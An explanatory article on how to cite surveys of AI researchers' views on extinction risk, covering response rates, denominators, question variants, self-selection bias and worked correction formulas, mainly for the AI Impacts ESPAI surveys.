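# Disclosing response rates and sampling caveats when citing surveys of AI experts' alarm

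## What a caveat about a survey of AI researchers tells the reader

Since 2016 AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, California, has four times put its Expert Survey on Progress in AI (ESPAI) to people who publish at leading AI conferences. Some of the questions ask for the probability that advanced AI will cause human extinction or something comparably bad, and the answers have made headlines. Most of the researchers invited never replied, however. Anyone who quotes the results has to decide whether to mention this, and may fear that mentioning it will rob the figure of its force. A typical sentence without the caveat is:

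> Between 38% and 51% of AI researchers see at least a 10% chance that advanced AI will lead to an outcome as bad as human extinction.

The percentages are those that Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2025), report from the 2023 survey. With the caveat, the sentence might become:

> Between 38% and 51% of the AI researchers who answered a 2023 survey saw at least a 10% chance that advanced AI would lead to an outcome as bad as human extinction. The response rate was 15%, and researchers worried about AI may have been more likely to respond.

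A writer who cites the survey without a caveat makes a claim about AI researchers in general. Adding the caveat limits the claim to the views of those who answered and gives the reader a reason to doubt that the others share those views.

The percentage in such a message is the headline share. Here it is a range because AI Impacts asked about catastrophe in four ways. Three were question variants, which are different wordings of one question, each given to a random subset of respondents. The response rate is the share of successfully invited people who answered. The preprint of *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports a rate of 15%.

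The sampling frame is the list from which surveyors choose whom to invite. In 2023 it included authors who had published the year before at any of six venues, among them the machine-learning conferences NeurIPS and ICML. Margaret Mitchell, chief ethics scientist at the AI company Hugging Face, objected in Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* that AI Impacts had left out the conferences devoted to AI ethics. Her objection concerns the frame, so it would apply even if every invited author had replied.

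Item non-response occurs when a respondent sees a question and skips it. ESPAI has little of it, since on average 96% of those who saw an ordinary question answered it. Most questions still have far fewer answers than the survey had respondents, because AI Impacts showed them only to a random part of the sample. According to AI Impacts' *FAQ* on the survey's methods, this has probably led some readers to think that only a handful of people answered the questions on extinction. Showing a question to a random part of the sample makes its results less precise but does not bias them, whereas respondents' choosing to skip it may make the results both less precise and biased.

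The caveat in the example concerns self-selection, which means that people decide for themselves whether to take part, for reasons that may be linked to their views. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, told Scientific American that he read the 2023 questions, found many of them written from an "AI-doomer, existential-risk perspective", and declined, which removed a sceptic from the results. Mitchell did not take part either, but her reason was unrelated to her opinions: she generally ignores e-mails from strangers asking her to do more work. She does suspect that people with less e-mail, and people keen to make their voices heard, are more likely to reply. *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) surveyed four groups of experts in 2012 and 2013, and the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, long a critic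 of AI's ambitions, similarly declined what he called a "biased questionnaire".

Self-selection can be drastic when a survey has no invitation list and respondents simply turn up. In *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), the audience at a Harvard event gave a mean probability of 50.5% to extinction or severe disempowerment through AI. Researchers answering a very similar ESPAI question gave 16.2%. Self-selection is unlikely to explain the whole gap, because the organisers also changed the wording, offered ranges instead of letting respondents give any number, and asked a different population more than two years later.

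### Ten researchers, four answers

Non-response bias is the error that arises when people who answer a survey differ in opinion from those who do not. Self-selection can cause it but does not always. Suppose a survey goes to ten researchers, five of whom are concerned, meaning they would give at least a 10% chance of extinction. Four answer, a response rate of 40%. If two of the four are concerned, the reported share is 50%, which is correct. If three are concerned, it is 75%, and if only one is, it is 25%. The response rate is the same in all three cases, so a reader cannot tell from it alone whether the result is wrong, or in which direction.

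The response rate limits how large the error can be. Suppose five of ten researchers are concerned. If eight answer, the headline share must lie between 37.5% and 62.5%, but if only four answer, it can fall anywhere from 0% to 100%. The error equals the proportion of people who didn't answer, multiplied by the difference in the share concerned between those who answered and those who didn't. If three of four respondents are concerned, the survey reports 75%, while only two of the six nonrespondents, or 33%, are concerned. Multiplying 0.6 by the difference of about 42 points gives an overestimate of 25 points. If the same share of respondents and nonrespondents were concerned, there would be no bias, even at a response rate of 5%.

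A lopsided result among four people may also be due to luck. If half of ten researchers are concerned and four are picked at random, three or more of those four will be concerned about one time in four. This is sampling error, and a larger sample reduces it. If 4,000 are picked at random from 10,000, the headline share will almost always be within two points of 50%. But a larger sample doesn't correct for a difference in willingness to answer. Suppose 60% of the concerned and 20% of the unconcerned reply, which is a selection ratio (written k) of 3. A survey of 10,000 people then collects 3,000 concerned answers and 1,000 others. The headline share is again 75% instead of 50%, with a margin of error of little more than one point. With 2,778 respondents, the 2023 ESPAI is well defended against the charge that its sample is small, but its size doesn't address the charge that its sample is skewed.

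In Müller and Bostrom's survey, two groups with very different response rates also gave different answers. The survey asked how likely it was that human-level machine intelligence, once it existed, would bring existential catastrophe. Participants in two conferences on artificial general intelligence, which Müller and Bostrom had hosted or organised, had a response rate of 65% and gave a mean estimate of 24%. Members of the Greek AI association had a response rate of 10% and gave a mean of 6%. The conference participants therefore made up a fifth of those invited but more than two-fifths of those who answered. The published mean for all respondents is 18%. Weighting each of the four groups by the number invited, instead of the number who answered, lowers it to about 12%. The direction of the shift is clear, but the 12% figure is too uncertain to quote, because the Greek mean rests on 26 people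 and the calculation assumes that nonrespondents in each group would have answered as the respondents did.

### Direct and indirect uncertainty

A margin of error and a warning about who answered express different kinds of uncertainty. *Communicating uncertainty about facts, numbers and science* (van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues, 2019), a review that draws on fields from forensics to climate science, distinguishes direct uncertainty about a fact or number from indirect uncertainty about the quality of the underlying evidence. Communicators usually express direct uncertainty as a range or a probability distribution, and indirect uncertainty as a list of caveats or a grade.

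One of their examples includes both kinds of uncertainty. Reviewers for Cochrane, a network that compiles evidence on medical treatments, estimated that giving cancer patients immunotherapy after surgery or radiotherapy multiplied their risk of dying over a given period by 0.94. They gave an interval from 0.83 to 1.06, which expresses direct uncertainty, and rated the evidence "high-quality", which expresses indirect uncertainty. If the trials had been badly run, the reviewers might have given the same interval with a worse rating.

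A response rate helps readers judge the quality of the evidence behind a survey's headline share. A rate of 15% doesn't by itself put a useful range around that share, though it can look like a margin of error when printed beside it. To get a range, readers would also have to assume something about how non-respondents differ from respondents. The span from 38% to 51% shows only how much the answer changed with the question's wording among people who chose to take part. It can be mistaken for a confidence interval, but non-response bias could put the true share outside it.

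Saying that worried researchers may have been more willing to answer is a verbal caveat, which states that uncertainty exists without quantifying it. Verbal caveats can concern either direct or indirect uncertainty. In an experiment reported in *The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics, on public trust*, Kerr, van der Bles and colleagues (2023) told some readers of a COVID-19 statistic that it "could be somewhat higher or lower", which expresses direct uncertainty in words. A warning about self-selection is more specific because the writer names a cause and hints at a direction. Whether readers respond to the two in the same way is an empirical question that the 2019 review does not address, because van der Bles and colleagues left the effects of indirect uncertainty for separate treatment.

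A communicator with enough judgement can sometimes convert indirect uncertainty into direct uncertainty. The review describes work in which medical experts put probabilities on the biases they suspected in weaker studies, which widened the intervals around the results. Van der Bles and colleagues also observe that error from unrepresentative samples is harder to quantify than sampling variation and may be larger. That possibility is serious for a survey with thousands of respondents and a 15% response rate, so a writer who reports only the margin of error might be disclosing the smaller part of the uncertainty.

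### What a caveat may change in the reader

Whether disclosure weakens or strengthens a message depends on which effect you consider. Van der Bles and colleagues sort the effects of communicating uncertainty into cognition, emotion, trust, and behaviour and decision-making. Narrower categories are more helpful for a message about AI researchers' alarm.

The most immediate outcome is the reader's estimate of the share of AI researchers who are concerned. This is easy to confuse with the reader's trust in the number. A reader may still think the share is about 40% but be less sure of it, or may fully trust the survey and still misremember the figure.

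Trust in the source is a rating of the people who produced the number. In *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers*, van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues (2020) measured it separately from trust in the number itself. They reasoned that admitting uncertainty makes an estimate less informative but may make the organisation behind it look more open. Such an admission can also affect perceptions of honesty and competence differently. In early studies by Johnson and Slovic on environmental health risks, most of one sample took a range as a sign of an honest government, while about a third of participants in a follow-up thought it made the government seem less competent. When a writer quotes an ESPAI figure, the writer and AI Impacts are different parties. Readers might credit the writer with candour but think less of the surveyors, and a single question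 about "the source" would not separate those judgments.

AI Impacts defends the survey partly by arguing that it disproves the common assumption that nobody who works in AI is worried about existential risk. The response rate hardly matters for that purpose. On the general question about long-run outcomes alone, about a thousand researchers who had published in leading venues gave at least a 10% chance to something as bad as extinction, and the opinions of those who didn't respond cannot reduce that number. The caveat therefore does little to weaken an argument that needs only a substantial number of worried researchers, but it rightly weakens one that relies on a claim about "half the field" much more.

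The remaining outcome is resistance to later criticism, meaning how well belief, trust and concern hold up once the reader hears of the weakness from someone hostile to the message. The British government faced criticism after its 2002 public dossier on Iraq's weapons failed to make clear the warnings in the underlying intelligence assessments. An official inquiry, the Butler Review, later called the omission "a serious weakness". Disclosing a response rate, though, would protect against only some of the criticism that ESPAI attracts. The researchers who spoke to Scientific American complained mainly about the assumptions in the questions, the choice of conferences, and funding from bodies linked to effective altruism, a philanthropic movement much concerned with AI risk.

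### Deserved and undeserved loss of confidence

A fall in one of these ratings may be appropriate. Kerr and colleagues point out that the size of the uncertainty around a number should affect how accurate people think it is, and may change the weight they give it in a decision. They also distinguish trustworthiness, a property of the communicator, from trust, which the receiver gives. Someone who read the sentence without the caveat and took it for a census of the field trusted it too much. If the caveat leads that reader to think "perhaps 40%, possibly a good deal less", the loss of confidence is justified.

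A survey can lose credibility unfairly when readers infer too much from the caveat. They might think a 15% response rate means that the other 85% disagreed, or dismiss the result as worthless, although a survey with a low response rate can still be accurate. Others will assume that any bias must exaggerate researchers' alarm. AI Impacts grants that AI safety researchers are probably more likely to take part, and that non-response bias is hard to eliminate. But it also found that people who did their undergraduate study in Asia were less likely than average to respond and gave higher probabilities of extinction, so their underrepresentation would lower the published figure. A worse error is to conclude from a doubtful survey that the danger is small, since a poor measurement of what researchers think is not evidence that AI is safe.

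A caveat can also raise readers' trust when it shouldn't. If it makes the writer sound candid, some readers may trust the number more, even though they have just learned a reason to trust it less. An experimenter who recorded only whether trust went up or down would count that as a success for disclosure.

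## Finding the response rate and the right denominator

A response rate is a fraction, and people who disagree about one have often divided by different numbers. Anyone checking a figure from a survey of AI researchers needs five counts:

1. the people the surveyors tried to invite, and the sampling frame they came from
2. the invitations that arrived
3. the people who answered at least one question
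4. the people who saw the particular question that the message quotes
5. the people who answered that question

The third count divided by the second is the response rate. The fifth divided by the fourth shows how much item non-response there was, and the fifth on its own determines the sampling error. When surveyors show each question to only some respondents, the fifth divided by the first is not a response rate, though it looks like one.

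Most of these counts are public for ESPAI. AI Impacts' own account of the 2022 edition, *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022), gives the number of people invited that year, and Grace and colleagues give the other public counts.

| | ESPAI 2022 | ESPAI 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| People AI Impacts tried to invite | about 4,271 | 20,066 |
| Invitations that failed | not given | 1,607 |
| Invitations that arrived | not given | 18,459 |
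| Answered at least one question | 738 | 2,778 |
| Reached the end | 536 | 2,650 |
| Answered on long-run outcomes | 559 | 2,704 |
| Answered on extinction from AI in general | 149 | 1,321 |
| Answered on extinction through loss of control | 162 | 661 |
| Answered on extinction within 100 years | not asked | 655 |

### ESPAI 2023, count by count

AI Impacts started with about 21,800 authors' names and found email addresses for 20,066 of them. The other 1,700 or so were in the sampling frame but had no chance to answer, so they count as a gap in coverage rather than as people who declined to take part. Another 1,607 emails bounced or failed, leaving 18,459 people. Of those, 2,778 (15.0%) answered at least one question.

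The rate also depends on which denominator and numerator the writer uses. The same 2,778 people are 13.8% of the addresses tried and 12.7% of the names collected. Of the people reached, 17.7% (3,270) opened the survey, though 492 of them answered nothing, and 14.4% (2,650) finished it. Each of these rates is correct if the writer labels it. They are close enough here that the choice makes little difference, but it could matter a good deal in a survey with many dead addresses or dropouts.

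The rate also depends on how hard the surveyors tried. *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (AI Impacts, 2023) describes a pilot that offered payment to 1,003 randomly chosen people and none to another 1,003. The paid group responded at a substantially higher rate, so AI Impacts offered everyone $50 for the roughly 15-minute questionnaire and sent repeated reminders. Reminders seem to matter a lot. AI Impacts reports in its FAQ that trial invitations in 2022 drew replies from 8–9% of recipients, compared with about 17% after several reminders. A low rate may reflect a small budget as much as a lack of interest among researchers.

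ESPAI's 15% response rate seems ordinary for a mailing of its size, although that doesn't show that the result is accurate. Grace and colleagues cite a 2003 analysis of 199 surveys, in which the median response rate was 26% but the expected rate for surveys sent to more than 20,000 people was around 10%. They also mention a survey of life scientists that got 15.7%. The 2003 analysis is old, though, and email use has changed since.

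The last two counts concern the question quoted in the message. In 2023 AI Impacts asked every respondent about the long-run outcome of advanced AI, and one possible answer was "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". Near the end it also gave each respondent one of the three extinction variants. About half got the general wording and about a quarter got each of the others. In total, 2,637 people answered one of the variants, which is 14% of those reached and 95% of those who answered anything, so at most one respondent in twenty skipped the extinction question or left before reaching it. Dividing only the 1,321 answers to the general variant by the 18,459 people reached would give a response rate of 7%, and the same method would give 3.5% for the variant with a time limit of 100 years. Both figures are too low because they count respondents who were given a different variant as if they had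 not responded.

### The 162 answers behind "half of AI researchers"

The claim that half of AI researchers see at least a 10% chance of human extinction from AI comes from the 2022 edition of the AI Impacts survey. AI Impacts invited about 4,271 people, drawn from a random half of the researchers who had published at NeurIPS or ICML the year before. Another team was surveying the other half. Of those invited, 738 (17%) replied. AI Impacts asked some of them one of two questions about extinction. The version about "human inability to control future advanced AI systems" drew 162 answers with a median of 10%, so at least half of those 162 people gave 10% or more.

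Most of the 4,271 researchers could not have answered this extinction question, because AI Impacts chose at random who saw it. Leaving out the rest therefore caused no bias. A critic who divides the 162 answers by 4,271, gets 3.8%, and objects that only 4% of researchers responded is using the wrong denominator. If AI Impacts had split the question into ten variants instead of two, the same calculation would give less than 1% for each variant, even if the researchers behaved in exactly the same way.

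The 17% response rate for 2022 is too high for the extinction questions, because only 73% of respondents finished the survey that year, compared with 95% in 2023. The question on long-run outcomes, which Grace and colleagues say went to all participants, got 559 answers in 2022, or 13% of those invited. That makes 13% the fairer rate to quote with a figure about catastrophe from that edition. AI Impacts rebuts the charge that respondents dropped out in large numbers, but it uses the 2023 figures, which don't apply to the 2022 edition. As an overall rate, 17% may be too low. AI Impacts gives no count of failed addresses for 2022, and if 8% failed, as in 2023, the overall rate was nearer 19% than 17%.

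Having only 162 answers limits precision. For a share *p* among *n* people picked at random, the 95% margin of error is about 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*). With *p* = 0.5 and *n* = 162, this is 7.7 percentage points. If exactly half of the 162 gave at least 10%, the share among everyone willing to take the survey probably lay between 42% and 58%. That range is wide, but it is still consistent with "about half". AI Impacts asked the same question in its 2023 survey and got 661 answers. The median was again 10%, and 51% of respondents gave at least that, with a margin of error of about four points. The 2022 figure may have other problems, but the small sample doesn't seem to have made it misleading.

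### Choosing the variant with the highest answer

Quoting only the loss-of-control variant is a more serious fault. In 2022 its median was 10%, but the general question on extinction and the question on long-run outcomes each had a median of 5%. A writer who reports that the typical researcher sees a 10% chance of extinction has picked the highest of three answers, and the reader can't tell that the others exist. Unlike sampling error, which is as likely to lower a figure as to raise it, picking the highest variant always raises the figure, even if every researcher replies.

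The higher median is also logically inconsistent with the lower one. Extinction through loss of control is one way AI might cause extinction, so it can't be more probable than extinction from AI by any route. AI Impacts suggested two explanations. The first was noise, since different random groups answered the two questions and their medians could differ by chance. The second was the representativeness heuristic, people's tendency to find a specific story more probable than a general one because it is easier to picture. In 2023 the medians were again 5% and 10%, with 1,321 and 661 answers, which makes noise a less likely explanation. If the wording raised the answers, the result from the loss-of-control question is the worst of the three to quote alone.

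The choice of question affects the median more than it affects the share of respondents giving at least 10%. Respondents favour round numbers, so the median can jump from 5% to 10% when only a few people change their answers, while the share moves more smoothly. In 2023 the share was 51% on loss of control, 47% on extinction in general, 41% on extinction within 100 years and 38% on long-run outcomes. The difference between the first two could be due to chance. Reporting that "the median researcher says 10%" therefore doubles the median that most of the questions support, whereas "half say at least 10%" overstates the share on those questions by about 3 to 12 points.

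A writer in 2022 could easily have avoided the problem by citing the question about long-run outcomes, on which 48% of 559 respondents gave at least a 10% chance to an extremely bad result such as extinction. That figure is nearly as striking as the one from the loss-of-control variant and is based on more than three times as many answers. In the same report, 25% of respondents put the chance at zero. By 2023 the 48% had fallen to 38%, although the median stayed at 5%, so anyone who still uses the older edition to support "half" should say which year it describes. In its summary of the 2023 results, AI Impacts gave the range across the four questions, writing that "a third to a half of participants gave 10% or more."

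The threshold can also change when a result is quoted. Grace and colleagues write in their abstract that up to 51.4% of respondents gave "at least" a 10% chance, but in the body of the paper they write "greater than" 10%. Only the abstract's wording can be right, because if more than half had answered above 10%, the median would be above 10% too, and it is exactly 10%. Since so many people chose round numbers, the share strictly above 10% could be much smaller than 51.4%.

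Headlines also shorten the event to "extinction", though all three variants of the extinction question cover "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". AI Impacts counts the combined wording among the real limitations of its survey, since nobody knows how respondents divided their probability between the two outcomes. It adds that some respondents mentioned risks other than extinction in their written comments.

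Even specialists can get such details wrong. In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) describes the survey as one of authors at NeurIPS, though the 2023 edition covered six venues, and reports that roughly 40% of respondents gave more than a 10% chance of catastrophe. Field also gives 2061 as the forecast date for AI that exceeds human performance, which comes from the 2016 edition; the 2023 forecast was 2047.

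### Surveys that asked something else

Another survey that people contrast with ESPAI did have a 4% response rate, according to AI Impacts. For that survey, published in 2025, O'Donovan and colleagues at University College London (UCL) collected over 4,000 answers from AI researchers, which implies roughly 100,000 invitations. About 3% of respondents named existential risk as their main worry. AI Impacts also says that the surveyors chose the population in a way that is not transparent and apparently excluded a fifth of the completed questionnaires. AI Impacts was defending its own survey here, so a careful writer would check those two criticisms against the UCL report before repeating them.

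The "3%" and "38% to 51%" figures come from different questions. O'Donovan and colleagues asked what researchers worried about most, while AI Impacts asked for a probability. A researcher can think extinction has a 10% chance and still name misinformation as the main worry, because misinformation is already here or seems more tractable. Respondents to the 2023 ESPAI appear to hold roughly this combination of views. When AI Impacts asked how much concern each of eleven scenarios deserved over the next thirty years, 86% chose "substantial" or "extreme" for the spread of false information. The next four were the manipulation of public opinion, dangerous groups making powerful tools, authoritarian control and economic inequality. None of the top five involved AI escaping human control. The UCL figure is good evidence against the claim that AI researchers worry most about extinction, but it doesn't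 contradict the ESPAI probabilities.

The UCL survey also had a different purpose, which was to learn how researchers' attitudes differ from other people's. A probability of extinction would be of little use for that. The survey compared researchers with the British public on matters such as training data, and Tech Brew (2025) reported that 25% of those working in the AI industry and 20% of the public thought companies should be free to train models on anything publicly available.

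The table compares these surveys with several others. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) reported the 2016 edition of ESPAI. The journal article on the 2022 and 2023 editions also gives counts for a 2019 survey by Zhang and colleagues and a 2022 survey of language-technology researchers by Michael and colleagues. A dash marks information a writer would still need to find before citing the survey.

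| Survey | Sampling frame | Invited | Answered | Response rate | What it measured, and the result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESPAI 2016 | NeurIPS and ICML authors | 1,634 | 352 | 21% | Chance of an extremely bad long-run outcome: median 5% |
| Zhang and colleagues, 2019 | NeurIPS and ICML authors | 2,652 | 524 | 20% | Similar question, reworded: median 2% |
| ESPAI 2022 | Random half of NeurIPS and ICML authors | about 4,271 | 738 | 17% | Same question as 2016: median 5%; 48% gave at least 10% |
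| Michael and colleagues, 2022 | Authors at computational linguistics conferences | target population of 6,323 | 327 | 5% of the target | Is an AI catastrophe as bad as nuclear war plausible this century? 36% agreed |
| ESPAI 2023 | Authors at six venues | 18,459 reached | 2,778 | 15% | Same question as 2016: median 5%; 38% gave at least 10% |
| ESPAI 2024 | Authors at leading venues | – | 1,580 | probably under 8% | – |
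| O'Donovan and colleagues, 2025 | AI researchers | roughly 100,000 (implied) | over 4,000 | 4% | Main worry: 3% named existential risk |
| Field, 2025 | AI experts | – | 111 | – | Should technical researchers be concerned about catastrophic risks? 78% agreed |
| Survey reported in November 2026 | AI researchers | – | – | – | More than half favoured slowing or stopping frontier AI |

The table can't show whether lower response rates go with more or less alarm, because the question changes from row to row. Even the two questions that look most alike, from the 2016 ESPAI and from Zhang and colleagues, differ in their definitions, and AI Impacts warns that much of the data isn't directly comparable. The 5% for Michael and colleagues is also a different kind of rate, because it divides the number of participants by the whole target population, some of whom may never have heard of the survey.

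AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* calls the 2024 ESPAI the largest survey of AI researchers "conducted at the time", but the same page lists 2,778 respondents for 2023. The claim is therefore wrong by number of respondents and should not be repeated. The page doesn't give a response rate, but AI Impacts says in its FAQ that the 2024 mailing included a link for people to explain why they were not taking part, and that only a handful "out of tens of thousands" used it. If at least 20,000 people received the survey and did not take it, the response rate was at most 7% to 8%, about half the 2023 rate. This inference rests on a loose phrase and is too rough to print as the response rate, but it is reason enough not to attach the 15% from 2023 to a 2024 figure.

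Field's 78% can be misquoted in a different way, as the share of experts who expect disaster. It is the share of respondents who agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. Someone might agree with that while thinking such a catastrophe very unlikely, much as one can want engineers to worry about bridges collapsing. Only 21% of the same respondents had heard of "instrumental convergence", the argument that AI systems with very different goals would tend to seek the same means, such as resources and their own survival.

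Before quoting the most recent survey in the table, a writer should go back to the original. Sandle (2026), in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, an article for the news site Digital Journal, reports that more than half of those questioned favour slowing or stopping frontier AI development, but doesn't give the number questioned or the number invited. In the 2023 ESPAI, AI Impacts asked instead which pace of progress would make respondents most optimistic about humanity's future, and did not offer stopping as an answer. Of 675 respondents, 35% chose somewhat or much slower progress, 27% the current speed and 38% faster progress. Opinion may well have shifted since then, but because the questions differ, comparing the two percentages doesn't measure the shift.

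### Why signed statements have no response rate

Messages about AI risk often cite signed statements alongside surveys. The best known is the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Extinction Risk*, which begins: "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority". A more recent one is *Pacing the Frontier* (July 2026). Neither has a response rate, so asking for one or inventing one would be a mistake.

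A response rate requires a list of people who had the chance to answer and some way for them to answer differently. People who disagree with a statement can only leave it unsigned, which makes them indistinguishable from people who agree but dislike the wording, whose employers discourage signing, or who never heard of it. A survey records disagreement, such as that of the 25% of respondents in 2022 who gave a zero chance of an extremely bad outcome. Even if a statement's organisers published a list of everyone they had approached, dividing the number of signatures by the length of that list would give only the share who signed, and the rest could not be counted as opponents.

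Dividing the number of signatories by the number of AI researchers in the world gives, at best, a minimum for the share who were willing to endorse the text in public. The share who agree with it could be many times larger. Signatures also don't show how likely the signatories think extinction is, because someone could want the risk treated as a global priority whether they put its probability at 1% or 50%.

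A signed statement lets readers look up who signed, judge their standing, and check whether they have since changed their minds, which anonymous survey answers do not allow. An accurate citation therefore gives the number of signatories or some of their names, along with what they signed. A citation that instead says "AI researchers say" or "most experts agree" makes a claim about proportions, which a list of signatures cannot support because it has no denominator.

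## Estimating how far self-selection could move the figure

About 15,700 researchers received an invitation to the 2023 ESPAI and didn't respond. How far their absence could distort the headline share depends on what one assumes about them.

### Worst-case bounds

A reader can calculate limits on the true share of concerned experts without assuming anything about non-respondents. Suppose 15% of those invited respond, and 40% of the respondents are concerned. Concerned respondents are then 6% of everyone invited (0.15 × 0.40 = 0.06). The true share is 6% if no non-respondents are concerned, and 91% (6% + 85%) if all of them are.

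These bounds cover every possibility, so they are correct but nearly useless. The interval is always as wide as the proportion of people who didn't respond, and inviting more people doesn't narrow it. *The Hidden 25 Percent*, an analysis of non-response in the 1980 General Social Survey of American adults, shows that with 25% not responding and a reported share of 50%, the true share could be anywhere from 37.5% to 62.5%. The analysis calls this range too wide for most useful purposes. The interval for ESPAI is more than three times as wide.

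The true share of concerned researchers could be 6% or 91% only if researchers behaved very strangely. For 6%, every concerned researcher must have answered the e-mail, along with fewer than one in ten of the others. For 91%, every unconcerned researcher must have answered, along with only about one in fifteen of the concerned. A critic who says the figure "could be 6%" or an advocate who says it "could be 91%" is therefore right but tells the reader little.

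### The selection ratio

A more informative estimate needs an assumption about how much readier concerned researchers were to answer. Let *p* be the true share concerned and *r* the proportion of unconcerned researchers who respond. If concerned researchers are *k* times as likely to respond, the proportion of them who do so is *kr*. Of everyone invited, *pkr* are then concerned respondents and (1 − *p*)*r* are unconcerned respondents. The reported share, *q*, is the first group divided by the sum of the two. Since *r* appears in every term, it cancels:

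> *q* = *pk* / (*pk* + 1 − *p*)

Solving for the true share gives the correction:

> *p* = *q* / (*q* + *k*(1 − *q*))

The same calculation is easier with odds, because it only requires dividing the reported odds by *k*. A reported share of 40% means odds of 2 to 3. If *k* is 2, the true odds are 1 to 3, which is a share of 25%. This can be checked with a group of 1,000 researchers, of whom 250 are concerned. If 24% of the concerned and 12% of the others respond, the survey collects 60 concerned answers and 90 unconcerned ones, so the reported share is 40%.

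The table applies the correction to a reported share of 40% and to the lowest and highest of the four ESPAI shares from 2023. The second and third columns show the response rates that each ratio implies if 15% respond overall and 40% of respondents are concerned.

| *k* | Concerned who respond | Unconcerned who respond | True share if 40% reported | If 37.8% reported | If 51.4% reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
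| 2/3 | 12% | 18% | 50% | 48% | 61% |
| 1 | 15% | 15% | 40% | 38% | 51% |
| 1.5 | 20% | 13% | 31% | 29% | 41% |
| 2 | 24% | 12% | 25% | 23% | 35% |
| 3 | 33% | 11% | 18% | 17% | 26% |

One can also start from a claim and ask what value of *k* would make it false. If the true share were a third, a *k* of only 1.33 would be enough to produce the observed 40%. If it were a tenth, *k* would have to be 6. Even slight self-selection could therefore make it false to say that "about half" of AI researchers are concerned, but the claim that a substantial minority are concerned would still hold if *k* were 3.

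Using a single *k* is a simplification. It divides researchers at a threshold of 10%, but someone who would answer 9% is probably about as likely to respond as someone who would answer 10%. If willingness to respond rises gradually with concern, *k* will depend on the threshold, and a value that suits the share above 10% may be wrong for the share above 50%.

### How large a ratio is plausible

The size of *k* came up on 6 January 2024 in the comments on *Survey of 2,778 AI authors* (Grace, 2024), a forum post presenting the 2023 results. A commenter called "lilly", who had experience running surveys, was sceptical of any survey with a 15% response rate and suspected that many unconcerned researchers had never opened this one. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, asked how large the bias was supposed to be. He reasoned that if concerned researchers were three times as likely to respond,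 the true share would be about 20% instead of 40% (the formula gives 18%). He thought this would be a significant revision, though probably comparable to the survey's other sources of error.

Christiano also found a threefold ratio implausible. The invitation described a survey about progress in AI, so worry about catastrophe could influence the decision to respond only indirectly. He argued that even a twofold effect would create a "piranha problem", the statisticians' term for the difficulty of supposing that one outcome has many large, independent causes. Payment should weaken the effect of opinions further, since it gives people a reason to respond that is unrelated to their views. The largest demographic differences in response were around 1.5 to 1. He took that as a reasonable guess for opinions too, which would mean that the 40% might really be 30% or 50%. The formula gives nearly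 the same range for ratios of 1.5 and 2/3.

The benchmark of 1.5 is somewhat low. Grace and colleagues report that researchers in industry were 61% as likely to respond as the base rate, but that base rate is lowered by including them. If they were a fifth of those invited, everyone else was about 1.8 times as likely to respond as they were. A ratio near 2 can therefore occur in this survey. However, working in industry plausibly affects how much time people have and what $50 is worth to them, while an opinion about extinction has no such direct connection with answering e-mail.

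In reply, lilly didn't propose a ratio, but argued that response rates below about 70% generally raise concerns about bias, and that at 15% nobody can rule it out. By lilly's account, JAMA, the American Medical Association's journal, asks for more than 60% in the surveys it publishes, and the BMJ for more than 65%. Respondents were also likely to be younger, lower-paid and more familiar with the previous survey than non-respondents. When Grace asked why anyone should trust the impression that researchers are unconcerned, lilly cited conversations with two friends who were computer science professors. Christiano's own impression of academic opinion matched the survey. Neither impression is strong evidence, since people's friends are a more selected sample than the respondents to any mass mailing.

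The journals' response-rate thresholds limit how far bias can move the figure. If 60% respond and 40% of them are concerned, the worst-case bounds are 24% and 64%, and *k* can be at most about 2.1, because at most 100% of the concerned can respond. At a response rate of 15%, the maximum *k* is about 10. A threshold is a sensible rule for an editor who can't investigate the biases of every submission, but it doesn't help estimate the bias in a survey that falls below it.

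The response rate itself doesn't predict the bias well either. In 2008 Groves and Peytcheva compiled results from 59 studies that had some way to measure non-response bias. According to a report by the US National Academies, they found very little correlation between the non-response rate and measured bias. The report notes that if the two had moved together, surveyors could have reduced bias simply by working harder to raise response rates. A later paper, *An empirical examination of the relationship between nonresponse rate and nonresponse bias*, argues that methodological flaws in most such research made the relationship hard to isolate. But its own two studies support the earlier conclusion, since samples with response rates as low as 10% produced highly accurate estimates "in certain cases".

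The formula helps explain this because it doesn't include the response rate. Suppose a quarter of researchers are concerned. A survey with a 60% response rate and a *k* of 2 will report 40%, while one with a 15% rate and a *k* of 1.1 will report 27%. The second is more accurate, though only the first meets JAMA's standard. We can't tell from the low response rate or the 59 studies whether ESPAI's figures are biased, since that depends on how strongly willingness to respond was linked to this particular opinion.

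Self-selection can be very strong when people know the subject in advance. The audience for the Harvard talk described in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* had chosen to hear about a book called *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Before the talk, their median estimate of the risk was about 50%, compared with 5% in ESPAI. The organisers also asked whether reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, and 93% agreed. In a 2023 national poll with the same wording, 70% of American voters agreed, as did about 40% of Harvard undergraduates in a 2024 survey. If self-selection explained the whole difference, *k* would be about 6 relative to the voters and about 20 relative to the undergraduates. Those values are probably too high, because the audience included very few undergraduates and opinion may have moved by 2026. They still give an idea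 of how strong selection on the topic can be, and ESPAI's organisers tried to prevent such selection.

### What ESPAI's own checks can exclude

The first safeguard was a vague invitation. In 2023, AI Impacts described the topic as "the future of AI progress" and didn't mention risk, so recipients who knew nothing else about the survey could not have been reacting to the extinction questions. But some recipients will have known more, because the e-mails named some of the organisers and their institutions and linked to past editions. AI Impacts responds that the linked pages don't give extinction much prominence. In 2022, it also tried various combinations of logos and affiliations, including those of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which is known for its warnings about AI, and saw no systematic effect on response rates.

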